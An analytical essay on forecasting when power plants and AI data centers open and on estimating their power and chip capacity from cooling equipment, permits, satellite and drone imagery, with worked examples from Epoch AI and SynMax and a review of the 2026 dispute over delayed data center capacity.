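A builder's schedule usually gives the date a project will open if nothing important goes wrong, but something often does. Suppose a plant needs a grid connection, a transformer, a permit and a trained crew, and each has an 80% chance of being ready on time. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four are ready on time is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Finishing three early doesn't make up for a delay in the fourth, because the plant needs all four to open.

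Developers also have reasons not to publish some of what they know, such as trouble with a lender or a supplier. Even honest developers tend to plan only for the problems they can foresee. Utility Dive quotes EIA's explanation that developers "may not anticipate the occurrence or duration of delays". The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this tendency the planning fallacy in 1979. They proposed setting aside the details of the project and asking how similar projects had turned out, a method planners now call reference class forecasting.

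To apply this method to EIA's data, an analyst would search past editions of the monthly inventory for projects that had the same technology as the new project, were at the same stage, and had about the same time left on their schedules. For each one, the analyst would subtract the opening date reported then from the actual opening date. The resulting list of delays is the forecast for the new project.

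Suppose that ten comparable projects opened 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months late. For a new project with a scheduled opening in June, the forecast would be:

- a 30% chance of opening on time
- an even chance of opening by about mid-July to August
- an 80% chance of opening by October.

Adjusting for the typical delay may improve average accuracy only modestly. In this example, the builder's own dates miss by 2.9 months on average, and adding the median delay of 1.5 months to each reduces this only to 2.5 months, because nobody can tell in advance which project will take an extra year. The range of likely completion dates is more valuable, because someone who plans around June alone has no warning that one project in five will be more than four months late.

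The method can go wrong if the analyst includes only projects that opened, because that leaves out cancellations and the slowest projects, which are still unfinished. Conditions also change, so an analyst who used delays from December 2022, when a third of solar capacity was behind schedule, would have been too pessimistic about 2023. The analyst also has to judge which projects are comparable. A group of very similar projects may contain only three cases, while a large group may include projects with little in common with the new one.

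Inside information about a project is still useful. For example, once a grid operator has energized a plant's connection, the average delay for plants without one no longer applies. Forecasters can adjust the usual delay to reflect such news or, better, compare the project with past ones that had reached the same stage. Satellite images can help by showing which stage a project has reached, whatever its developer reports.

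### Telling whether a plant is running

A plant that has opened may still stand idle. Engineers measure how much a plant runs by its capacity factor, the electricity it produces in a period divided by what it would have produced at full power throughout. In many countries nobody publishes this for individual plants, so several groups have tried to estimate it from satellite data. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, did so in 2018 for coal plants, including Chinese ones. WattTime, a US nonprofit, helped extend the idea worldwide through Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions for individual facilities.

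Like a data center, a coal plant has to get rid of heat, because it turns less than half of its fuel's heat into electricity. Many plants do this with cooling towers, which send up white plumes when their moist air meets cooler air outside. Coal plants that wash sulfur out of their exhaust with water also release a visible plume from the chimney. Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels are small enough to show a large plume, and infrared sensors can detect hot equipment or warm water leaving the plant.

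To estimate a power plant's output from satellite images, researchers mark the position of each tower and chimney and train a model on images of plants whose output at the time was known. The model then labels images of other plants as on or off, or estimates how hard each plant was running. Averaging the results from many images gives a capacity factor for the year. Multiplying that by the plant's capacity gives its electricity output, and multiplying the output by a factor for its fuel type gives its emissions.

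Even a model that never mislabeled an image would make errors, because it sees only a few moments of the year. If a plant runs 60% of the time and 50 clear images catch it at random moments, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. With four clear images in a month, it is about 24 points. So a yearly estimate can be informative when a monthly one for the same plant is close to a guess.

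Sentinel-2 passes over at around 10:30 in the morning, so collecting more images does not fix errors that come from the time of day. A gas plant that runs mainly in the evening, when demand peaks and solar output falls, will look idle in nearly every image. Treating a coal plant's morning output as typical will give a wrong estimate if the plant slows down at midday to make room for solar power.

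The method depends most on how a plant cools itself. It works best for large coal plants with tall cooling towers or wet sulfur removal. It works badly, or not at all, for:

- plants that draw cooling water from a river or the sea and return it warm, which produce no plume from a tower
- plants with dry cooling, which release hot air without vapor
- simple gas turbines, which have no steam to condense.

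The same plant makes a long plume on a cold, damp day and almost none on a hot, dry one, so a model that ignores the weather may wrongly infer a shutdown in summer. Infrared sensors can help monitor plants cooled by river or sea water, but Landsat's thermal pixels are about 100 m across, too coarse to show a small outlet. Data centers raise similar difficulties because many use dry cooling, which is one reason SynMax flew thermal drones over them.

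Researchers can check these models only where they have metered output. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes hourly figures for most large fossil-fuel plants, and European grid operators publish output for large generating units. Satellite estimates would often be most useful in countries without such data, but the models may do worse there because plants burn different coal or use different equipment. Wealth maps also lost accuracy when the training data left out the country being mapped.

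### Why analysts can check power plant forecasts

Annotators dated the building sites in SMART by searching through years of Google Earth images by eye, because Goldberg and colleagues found that national databases of construction projects were often incomplete, unreliable or unavailable. Two sets of annotators labeled the same 50 sites and agreed well, which shows that the labels are consistent. But with no official record to check against, the completion dates treated as true are still the annotators' judgments from the images.

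US law requires developers to report their power plants, and EIA's monthly inventory lists each plant with its planned start date, so successive editions show whether the date has moved. Anyone who saved a forecast can later compare it with the month in which the owner reported that the plant had started, and for large fossil-fuel plants with the hourly output as well. Owners make mistakes on these forms, and EIA labels the monthly inventory preliminary, but old editions still list projects that developers later abandoned. Data centers have no public register like this, so anyone grading forecasts of their opening dates has to find the actual dates first.

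## Estimating a data center's capacity from its cooling equipment

There is no public register of data centers, so outsiders have to estimate a site's capacity from what it needs to run. The most useful clue is the cooling equipment, which must handle the site's busiest hour and is outdoors at most AI data centers. Epoch AI counts and measures this equipment, uses the result to estimate the site's IT power in megawatts, and then estimates how many chips that power could run. The power estimate is mostly an engineering calculation, but the chip estimate can be off by much more because it usually depends on a guess about which chips the owner has bought.

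### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centers with text, such as news stories, company announcements, other firms' databases and social media posts. It learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, staff looked through images of the county and noticed a large patch of cleared land. They recognized the buildings beside it because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, staff also came across halls belonging to AWS and Microsoft.

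Cooling units, backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory only when they appear together. FAS warns that a substation next to a data hall may serve something else. It also doubts that analysts can find large data centers in images without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can look too generic. IARPA's search for building sites had a similar problem with false alarms. The method is therefore much better at measuring known sites than at finding unknown ones, which is one reason the dataset covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

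Epoch AI adds a planned site to the dataset only if construction has started and it thinks the site has a significant chance of completion. This rule excludes most speculative projects of the kind that made the queue for US grid connections a poor guide to new power plants. It also means the dataset seldom extends more than two or three years ahead.

### From fans to megawatts

The idea of reading cooling capacity from fans is older than the AI boom. *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* describes software that finds cooling equipment in aerial photographs. It estimates the capacity of air-cooled units from the number of fans and that of cooling towers from the fans' diameter. Epoch AI built its own model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its regression for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans on each unit, and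 it has a separate model for cooling towers. Two formulas then turn the capacity of one unit into power for the site:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which makes the total heat to remove somewhat greater than the heat from the IT equipment. The overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

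An analyst first has to identify the type of equipment. A cooling tower evaporates water, so one of its fans can remove far more heat than a fan of the same size that blows dry air over a coil. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on image resolution. If a tower's capacity rises with the area of its fans, overestimating the diameter of a 5.5 m fan by one 30 cm pixel raises the capacity estimate by about 11%, and overestimating it by one 50 cm pixel raises the estimate by about 19%.

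Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, is the worked example in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It describes a building with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5 m fans, and the model puts the total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The ground truth is the flow of cooling water in a permit document, 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

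- 144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the permit's figure covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environment agency, lists 144,480 gallons per minute as the total for 14 towers in Buildings 1 and 2. Each tower has two cells, each with one fan and a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute. Seven towers would therefore handle 72,240 gallons per minute, or about 106 MW. Either the model's 210.5 MW also covers both buildings, or it is too high by a factor of two.

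The first explanation is much more likely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 MW of IT power, which could not need 210 MW of cooling. The generators also support this explanation. NDEE lists 81 large diesel generators for the two buildings, which at full load would burn fuel containing about 590 MW of heat. Large diesels typically turn 35 to 40% of that into electricity, or 207 to 236 MW. That is about right for the two buildings' estimated facility power of 190 MW (158 MW of IT power × 1.2), but far too little if each building had 210 MW of cooling. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, lists Building 1 at 87 MW, which is also consistent with the first explanation. The model did well here, with a figure of about 105 MW per building.

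Estimating IT power from cooling capacity is less straightforward. Dividing 105 MW of cooling by 79 MW of IT power gives an overhead of 1.33, which is above the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google. If one of a building's seven towers were a spare, the other six would supply 90 MW and the overhead would be a plausible 1.14, but someone counting fans from above can't tell a spare tower from a working one.

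The permit's figure also relies on the convention of 3 gallons per minute per ton, which assumes that the water cools by 10°F in the tower. If the water cooled by 12°F, the same flow would carry away 20% more heat. The model matched the towers' nominal rating, but nobody has published a measurement of the heat they actually remove.

### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips a site has. Epoch AI then calculates the power from the chips and trusts the result more than an estimate from cooling equipment:

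IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14, from Nvidia's reference design for its GB200 system, which holds 72 B200 chips in a rack. More often the number of chips is unknown, and the calculation runs the other way:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

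H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead accounts for the parts of a server other than the AI chips, such as ordinary processors and memory. Epoch AI calculates an overhead of 1.53 for the GB200 system, and its *Estimation* uses 1.82 for H100 servers. The table shows the results for one building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, if its 103 MW of IT power were filled with H100s or with B200s.

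| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| × server overhead | 1.82 | 1.53 |
| × IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| = IT power per chip | 1,452 W | 2,093 W |
| Chips in 103 MW | 70,900 | 49,200 |
| 8-bit operations per second, per chip | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Computing capacity | 70,900 H100e | 124,300 H100e |

The building holds fewer B200s than H100s but gets 75% more computing capacity from the same power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000 H100e for a building, in line with the B200 column. A Microsoft building in San Antonio provides a check on the H100 column. Globaia's (2026) copy of Epoch AI's dataset lists 12,963 H100s and 19 MW of IT power for the first part of that site, or 1,466 W per chip.

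When no company has disclosed which chips a data center uses, Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of what the owner has bought, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes B200s. For a Google site opening in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPUs, Google's own chips. Some of the purchase estimates were themselves based on data centers, so Epoch AI uses only the independent ones to avoid circular reasoning.

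Images can occasionally help identify the chip. At Abilene, the third and fourth buildings had the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI inferred that they had the same number of servers, each using slightly more power. This fit Nvidia's B300, a newer chip whose sales were growing at the time.

### Power errors and chip errors

Omaha shows how little the power figure reveals about computing. Epoch AI gives all five buildings there, including two that it only expects, the same IT power:

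| Building | Opening | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The tenfold increase comes entirely from assumptions about which TPUs Google will install. Even with an exact fan count for Building 5, the computing estimate could be off by a factor of two or more if Google used an older generation or kept the newest chips for another campus.

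Computing capacity per megawatt varies even more between countries. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in northern China, has an estimated 169 MW of IT power and 213,211 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Globaia's copy of the dataset lists the campus at 31,885 H100e, or about 190 per megawatt, compared with more than 1,200 at Abilene. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* implies about 480 per megawatt for a site with Huawei's own chips. If the chips at Zhangbei were B200s, the campus would have more than six times the estimated capacity but look much the same in satellite images.

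When estimates for many sites are added up, errors in counting chillers partly cancel, but a wrong assumption about which chips Google installed in 2026 skews the estimate for every Google building from that year in the same direction. For a single site, errors in IT power and in computing capacity per megawatt multiply. If the estimate of IT power is right to within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, and that of capacity per megawatt to within, say, 1.5, then the estimate of the site's computing capacity is right to within a factor of about 1.7 in 80% of cases, provided that the errors are unrelated.

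### How accurate the power estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. The same chiller removes more heat on a cool day, or when it can supply warmer water, and an image does not show which conditions the designer assumed. FAS points out that an image doesn't show fan speed either.

In practice, Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, it calls its estimates near-perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its predictions were 77% to 118% of that value. The reference values also have errors, since calculating power from a chip count relies on standard overheads.

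A more serious problem is that Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, after finding larger errors. Suppose a model is 30% too high at one site and 10% too high at another. Dividing all its estimates by 1.2 brings both to within 9% of the truth. But this is little evidence of the model's accuracy at a third site, because the analyst chose 1.2 to suit the first two.

Statisticians can say how much this flatters a model in the simplest case, an ordinary linear regression. If it has p adjustable numbers and n reference sites, and the random error has variance σ², then on average

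squared error at the reference sites = σ² × (1 − p/n)

squared error at similar new sites = σ² × (1 + p/n)

With ten reference sites and four adjustable numbers, the typical error at new sites would be about 1.5 times the error at the reference sites (√(1.4 / 0.6)). With ten adjustable numbers, the model would match all ten references perfectly, but that match would not show how accurate it is at new sites. The usual way to estimate that accuracy is to leave out one site, tune the model on the rest, predict the missing site, and repeat this for each site.

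Epoch AI's general margin for IT power is a better figure to use. Under that margin, 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% are within a factor of 1.7 and fewer than 1% are off by more than a factor of two.

FAS reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus, xAI's first campus in Memphis, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. That range is too wide to be much of a test, and the FAS author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this is a sympathetic assessment. Colossus is also hard to estimate because it has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

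### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI compares different kinds of evidence when it has them. For the Abilene data center, it had six estimates of facility power, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy, so the lowest estimate was 5% below its choice and the highest 29% above.

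Agreement among six estimates is reassuring only to the extent that their errors are unrelated, as was true when combining night lights with official GDP. Two company documents may repeat one engineer's number. An analyst may also use the same peak PUE to convert a cooling estimate and a chip estimate to facility power, in which case assuming 1.2 instead of 1.4 would lower both results by 14%.

In September 2026 an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six buildings with 618 MW had been delivered, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI notes that this matches the IT power per building that Crusoe, the campus's developer, had reported earlier. The statement is good evidence that the figure for Abilene is right, but weaker evidence for the cooling model, because the developer had already supplied the number.

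### Equipment mistaken for something else

The error margins above assume that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus, misread condensers led the model to put one building at 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists that building at 369 MW of IT power and 446,000 H100e. The mistaken figure was three to four times too high, depending on whether it is compared with facility or IT power. An error that size would almost never happen under the bell curve above, which doesn't account for misidentified equipment.

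The cooling model is listed among the methods for Abilene and Omaha but not for Fairwater. Even without the 1.5 gigawatt reading, early estimates for Fairwater were high. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts for four buildings, about a gigawatt each, and warned that the estimate was more speculative than its others. Microsoft has since redesigned the later part of the campus, which explains some of the revision but not the change for the first building, whose cooling equipment already looked complete from above in September 2025.

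The standard AWS hall has no fans for the model to count, so analysts have to use permits instead. Epoch AI found that plans for one of the data centers Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 diesel generators. Multiplying the number of generators by each one's rating gives the backup capacity. At Omaha, backup capacity roughly matches the estimated load, but the same calculation would understate power at the growing number of large AI sites with less backup than peak load.

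### Buildings that don't run AI

A data hall can have the estimated power and still not hold AI chips. On April 10, 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a cut in its estimate of the final capacity of Meta's Prometheus campus, from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Epoch AI had assumed that five existing data centers were the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s, and that the first of several tent-like buildings was for AI. An industry expert familiar with the project told Epoch AI that both assumptions were wrong. Better images would not have corrected them, because the buildings were data centers and had cooling equipment.

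Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* has since raised the projection to 1.16 million H100e for 2028, of which about 175,000 come from six more tents.

In a shared building, the cooling equipment sets only an upper limit on the AI capacity. At a site in Melbourne, Australia, the dataset copied by Globaia records 53 chillers with 20 fans each, more than enough for the 18,400 chips that the operator Firmus had announced. Epoch AI kept to the announced number, equivalent to 41 MW, and did not assume that AI chips filled the rest of the building. For a building in Atlanta where xAI is one of several tenants, Epoch AI used the chip count from public documents and did not attribute all the cooling to xAI.

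An estimate of a site's capacity is much more certain than an estimate of how much capacity a given AI company controls, because it is often harder to find out who uses the chips than how many there are. Epoch AI names an owner for 86 of 96 sites but a user for only 71, and it labels some of those names "speculative", including Google DeepMind at Omaha. AI companies rent computing capacity from cloud companies, often on secret terms, and the split between users can change without any change to the cooling equipment.

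### Capacity and actual use

Chillers show how much heat a site can remove, which is usually more than it produces on a given day because some chips are idle or under maintenance. Epoch AI recently counted 99 sites with 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. At the typical 60 to 80% of capacity, they would draw about 12 to 16 gigawatts on average.

Confusing capacity with average use can reverse a comparison. The headline about Fairwater and Los Angeles compared the campus's planned capacity of 3.3 gigawatts with the city's average use of 2.4 gigawatts. At 60 to 80% of capacity, the campus would have drawn 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts, so it might have used less power than the city even if the capacity estimate had been right.

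Some images give hints about how much of the equipment is in use. In a December 2025 image of Zhangbei, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers on two buildings. Warm air would have melted it, so those units were probably off while others ran, according to the notes in Globaia's copy of the dataset. At Prometheus, infrared drone video from August 31, 2026 showed hot roof vents on four of six tents (67%). It also showed that turbines with 69% of the adjacent power plant's capacity were running. Epoch AI concluded that four tents were operational.

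Like images of plumes at coal plants, these observations show which equipment was on at one moment, but not how hard the chips were working or what they were working on. A hall of chips training a model can look identical to one serving millions of users, even in infrared.

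## Predicting opening dates: SynMax's test and the dispute over delays in 2026

Cooling equipment indicates how much power a hall can use, but not when the hall will start using it. Epoch AI and SynMax both estimate opening dates from building stages that satellites can see. Such forecasts have had few public tests, and SynMax ran the most detailed one on its own model in 2026. That year, several firms published very different estimates of how many data centers would open late.

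### From a building stage to a date

Epoch AI estimates when a data hall will open by counting from the date it is roofed. It usually adds 150 days for interior work, racks and networking, so a hall roofed on January 15, 2027 would open on June 14, or later if cooling or power equipment was still missing. Epoch AI gives no range around this typical figure, so a reader can't tell how often a hall takes 100 days or 250.

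SynMax starts counting earlier, from the first permanent structures on a plot. *Datacenters*, SynMax's guide to its database, gives 114 days from that point for the fastest build and 413 for the median. The dates SynMax publishes for individual sites imply 821 days for the slowest. The table applies these lags to two 50 MW halls that the developer DataOne is building in Vineland, New Jersey, for the cloud company Nebius. The reported dates come from IIR Energy, which sells lists of industrial projects and supplies the list of sites SynMax watches.

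| | Days after first structures | First hall | Second hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First structures | 0 | March 12, 2025 | January 22, 2026 |
| Earliest opening | 114 | July 4, 2025 | May 16, 2026 |
| Median opening | 413 | April 29, 2026 | March 11, 2027 |
| Latest opening | 821 | June 11, 2027 | April 22, 2028 |
| Opening reported by IIR | | October 31, 2025 | February 27, 2026 |

IIR's date for the second hall was 36 days after the first structures appeared and 78 days before SynMax's earliest date. SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) calls IIR's date physically impossible.

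An analyst can also work backward from a reported date. If a hall is due on June 30, 2027, a typical builder would have had structures standing by May 13, 2026. If none are standing by March 8, 2027, the hall will miss its date even at the fastest pace on record. Before any structures exist, SynMax counts from land clearing. One site in SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* had only cleared land on March 13, 2026, and its median predicted opening date was 639 days later.

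At this stage each forecast uses only one observation, so two sites whose first structures appear on the same day get the same three dates. SynMax defends this with data on 138 projects due in 2025, which made up about 82% of the capacity added in the United States that year. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that large campuses went up about as fast as small sites, and that both the fastest and the median builds were five months shorter than in its older data. SynMax left extreme cases out of the medians, including the tents that Meta put up to house AI chips. It does not say whether it also left out unfinished projects, which would make the typical build look too fast.

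In July 2026 SynMax added a forecast that responds to the pace of work. It scores each site 0, 1 or 2 every week for visible progress, and weeks before the first structures appear count at half weight. The total is typically about 56 at completion, so a site with 28 has done roughly half of the usual visible work. According to SynMax's *The WPI Online Date Is Live*, the forecast moves between the earliest and latest dates depending on how fast the total rises. This should help with stalled sites, because a fixed lag of 413 days doesn't account for stalls.

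### Finished halls and running halls

Neither method can detect when a hall starts running, because photographs don't show whether the grid connection is live or the racks are in place. In April 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the power operating at Abilene from 0.6 to 0.3 GW, after a post by Oracle implied that less of the campus was running than its appearance suggested.

Drones with thermal cameras can fill part of this gap. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* (2026) describes flights over a campus in Red Oak, Texas, where four 52 MW halls looked complete but only two were giving off heat. One of the hot halls was running by January 21, although IIR still listed it as under construction and due on February 28. According to SynMax, heat from the exchangers distinguishes a building that is running AI workloads from one that only has power.

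The first hall at Vineland was cold on March 9 and June 3, 2026. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (2026) shows that by June 25 some of the hall's cooling banks were warm and 25 of the site's 62 generators were running. The hall therefore began running 448 to 470 days after the first structures appeared, five to eight weeks later than the median forecast and seven to eight months later than IIR's date.

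Forecasts can also give opening dates that are too late. In Afton, Texas, Galaxy Digital turned a Bitcoin mine into a 200 MW AI hall. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026) reports that the hall opened in early July 2026, while SynMax's progress scores pointed to early October and IIR's list gave November 30. The site already had buildings and a power connection, so satellite images showed little change. The lags used in forecasts come from ordinary construction and will mislead whenever a company converts an existing site.

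SynMax charges $1,000 for a commissioned drone flight. Flying over 168 projects every month would cost about $2 million a year, so it makes sense to reserve the flights for halls that already look finished.

### What SynMax tested

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* uses data as it stood on September 8, 2025. At that time, IIR listed 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that were due to open by June 30, 2026. SynMax compared each reported date with its own forecast, then checked which projects had opened. Only 5.5 GW opened on time.

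| Where the reported date fell | Projects | Capacity | Share of capacity that missed its date | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 99% | 282 days |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 106 days |
| Anywhere before its median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 69% | 192 days |
| Whole list | 168 | 11 GW | 50% | |

The last row is the base rate. A prediction that every project would be late would have been right for half of the capacity, so the forecasts are useful only to the extent that they beat 50%.

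A reported opening date earlier than SynMax's earliest estimate strongly predicted delay. Eleven of the 12 projects with such dates missed them, and the exception was a 30 MW facility. If each project had an even chance of being late, the probability of 11 or more being late would be about 1 in 315. The evidence is somewhat weaker if several of the 12 were buildings on one campus, because those tend to be delayed together. Many of these cases may also have been easy to predict. In September 2025, SynMax gave a 50 MW project in Warrenton, Virginia, almost no chance of meeting its June 2026 date because the land had not been cleared.

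This rule raises few false alarms but misses most of the delays. It flagged 2.2 GW of the 5.5 GW that was late, or 40%. Flagging every project due before SynMax's median date catches far more. These are the results in gigawatts, assuming that SynMax used the same definition of lateness throughout:

| | Late | On time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported date before SynMax's median | 5.2 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
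| All other projects | 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |

The median rule flagged nearly all of the late capacity, but it also flagged 2.3 GW that opened on time. Of the 100 flagged projects, 34 opened on time. The most useful result may be that about 91% of the capacity the rule did not flag arrived on time (second row). Overall, the median rule was right for 76% of capacity and the earliest-date rule for 70%.

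### Weak points of the test

The groups in SynMax's results are inconsistent. A date before the median must fall either before the earliest date or between the earliest date and the median, so the first two groups should add up to the third. Together they contain 51 projects and 5.5 GW, but the third contains 100 projects and 7.5 GW. The difference may come from the phrase "within 90 days", which SynMax applies to all three groups but does not explain. If it means that SynMax ignored delays under 90 days, or counted only some projects, the false-alarm figures above would change.

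SynMax also says that accuracy "at the median date" was close to 50%, as it should be for the midpoint of a distribution. Its table shows 69%, which is consistent with theory because the group includes every date before the median, and most of those should fail more than half the time. Checking whether the medians themselves are right would require knowing how many projects finished before their own median dates, which SynMax has not published.

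The dates used to check the forecasts are also unreliable. SynMax forecasts when construction will finish but checked its forecasts against startup dates, which vendors usually give only to the nearest quarter. IIR's records can also be months early or late. IIR listed the hall at Vineland as operational when it was cold, and the hall at Red Oak as under construction when it was running.

The lags have also changed since the tested version. In March 2026, SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) put the earliest opening of the first Vineland hall at December 24, 2025, 287 days after its first structures. By June that date had moved to July 4, 2025, 114 days after them. The 99% result therefore probably comes from the older, longer lags. Under those, IIR's October date for the hall was impossible, and the hall did turn out to be late. Under the current lags, the same date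 falls almost four months after the earliest opening and would not be flagged. A shorter minimum lag will flag fewer projects, and nobody has yet tested how many real delays it will miss.

### The capacity that was not on the list

SynMax reports that 10 GW had come online across the wider market by June 2026, including 5.3 GW from projects added to the database after September 8, 2025. Adding the 5.5 GW from the original list gives 10.8 GW, so one of the figures must be loosely rounded or measured differently. Either way, about half of the capacity that opened was missing from the September 2025 list.

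This omission matters as much as the delays. An analyst who took the September list at face value would have forecast 11 GW, very close to the real total, because the late projects and the missing ones almost canceled out. An analyst who correctly expected half of the listed capacity to slip and cut the forecast to 5.5 GW would have been wrong by nearly half. Dropping every project that the median rule flagged would have left 3.5 GW, about a third of what arrived. A forecast of the total therefore needs to allow for unlisted projects as well as delays, and this test gives only one measurement of how large that allowance should be.

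Most of the missing projects probably had structures standing in September, unless they were unusually fast or were conversions. The vintage dates from only 295 days before the end of June, and SynMax's median build takes 413 days from the first structures. Satellites could have photographed the projects, but neither IIR nor SynMax had them on a list of places to look.

According to SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update*, the firm watched more than 95% of the capacity that IIR listed, but that figure excludes any capacity IIR had not found. The *Vulcan Monthly Update* adds that SynMax often does not monitor small and urban sites because changes there are harder to detect. SynMax at first reported no clearing at a 40 MW project near Glasgow. When it rechecked its archive, it found that the land had been cleared in January 2026, but the plot was so small that the work fell below its detection threshold.

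### How many projects are late?

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity due in 2026 would not open that year. In April the Financial Times used SynMax data to report that about 40% of projects would miss their dates by more than three months. In June the research firm SemiAnalysis replied that its own forecast for the end of 2026 had hardly changed in six months. Sightline, SynMax and SemiAnalysis all sell such forecasts, so each gains if customers distrust the others.

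Much of the disagreement comes from which projects analysts count as due in 2026. Suppose builders are working on 20 GW due that year, of which 2 GW will slip into 2027, and developers have announced another 10 GW for 2026 on land that nobody has cleared. Two analysts can both expect 18 GW to open in 2026 and still report different delay rates. One who counts all 30 GW finds that 12 GW will be late, or 40%, while one who leaves out the uncleared sites finds that 2 of 20 GW will be, or 10%.

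The published estimates differ in the same way:

| Estimate | What it counts | Due in 2026 | Share expected to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | Sites over 50 MW announced since 2024, worldwide | 16 GW | 30–50% |
| SynMax, April | Every project that had claimed a 2026 opening | over 30 GW | about two-thirds |
| SynMax, July | IIR's US forecast | 21 GW | 24–33% |
| SemiAnalysis, June | US projects, with speculative ones moved to 2028 or later | 21 GW | already deducted |

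SynMax alone gave shares ranging from a quarter to two-thirds within four months, mainly because it changed the denominator. Its expected total for 2026 also changed. In April it thought about 200 projects totaling 10 GW were likely to open that year. In July it gave 14 to 16 GW and said it had held this view consistently since January.

Reports also differ on what these percentages measure. Sightline Climate's own statement gives 30 to 50% as a share of capacity, while Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, describes it as a share of projects. SynMax's account of the 40% figure refers to "energy projects", which could include power plants, but Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) applies it to data centers.

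### Sightline's list

Sightline Climate found about 140 projects due to open in 2026, totaling 16 GW, but only 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had been announced but had passed no further milestone, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. If only the projects under construction opened, the shortfall would be 69%. Sightline estimated a shortfall of 30 to 50%, which means that 8 to 11 GW would open, 3 to 6 GW more than it found under construction. So it either expected many builders to beat the usual schedule or suspected that it had not found all of the construction.

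Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied for SemiAnalysis in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, arguing that Sightline had missed a great deal of capacity. By their count, the two largest cloud companies had more than 5 GW under construction, not including third-party developers. They think Sightline tracks mainly large, publicized projects, which are the most likely to slip.

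Figures for 2025 support them. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) puts Sightline's worldwide total for 2025 at nearly 6 GW, while SynMax counted about 11 GW in the United States alone. Sightline leaves out smaller sites and those announced before 2024, which explains some of the gap. But a list that covers perhaps half of the capacity that opens can't support a claim about half of all data centers.

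Knuhtsen and colleagues also show how announcements inflate the denominator. The Cloudburst project in San Marcos, Texas, is a planned 1.2 GW campus, but only its 50 MW first phase is due in 2026. They found public trackers that listed all 1.2 GW for that year. This error puts 24 times the capacity planned for 2026 in the denominator and counts nearly all of it as delayed. They think even the 50 MW will probably be late, because work on the building's shell had not started by June.

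They are less convincing about where the error came from. They blame models that people quickly built from press releases using AI tools, but offer no evidence that Sightline built its list this way.

### What a stable forecast proves

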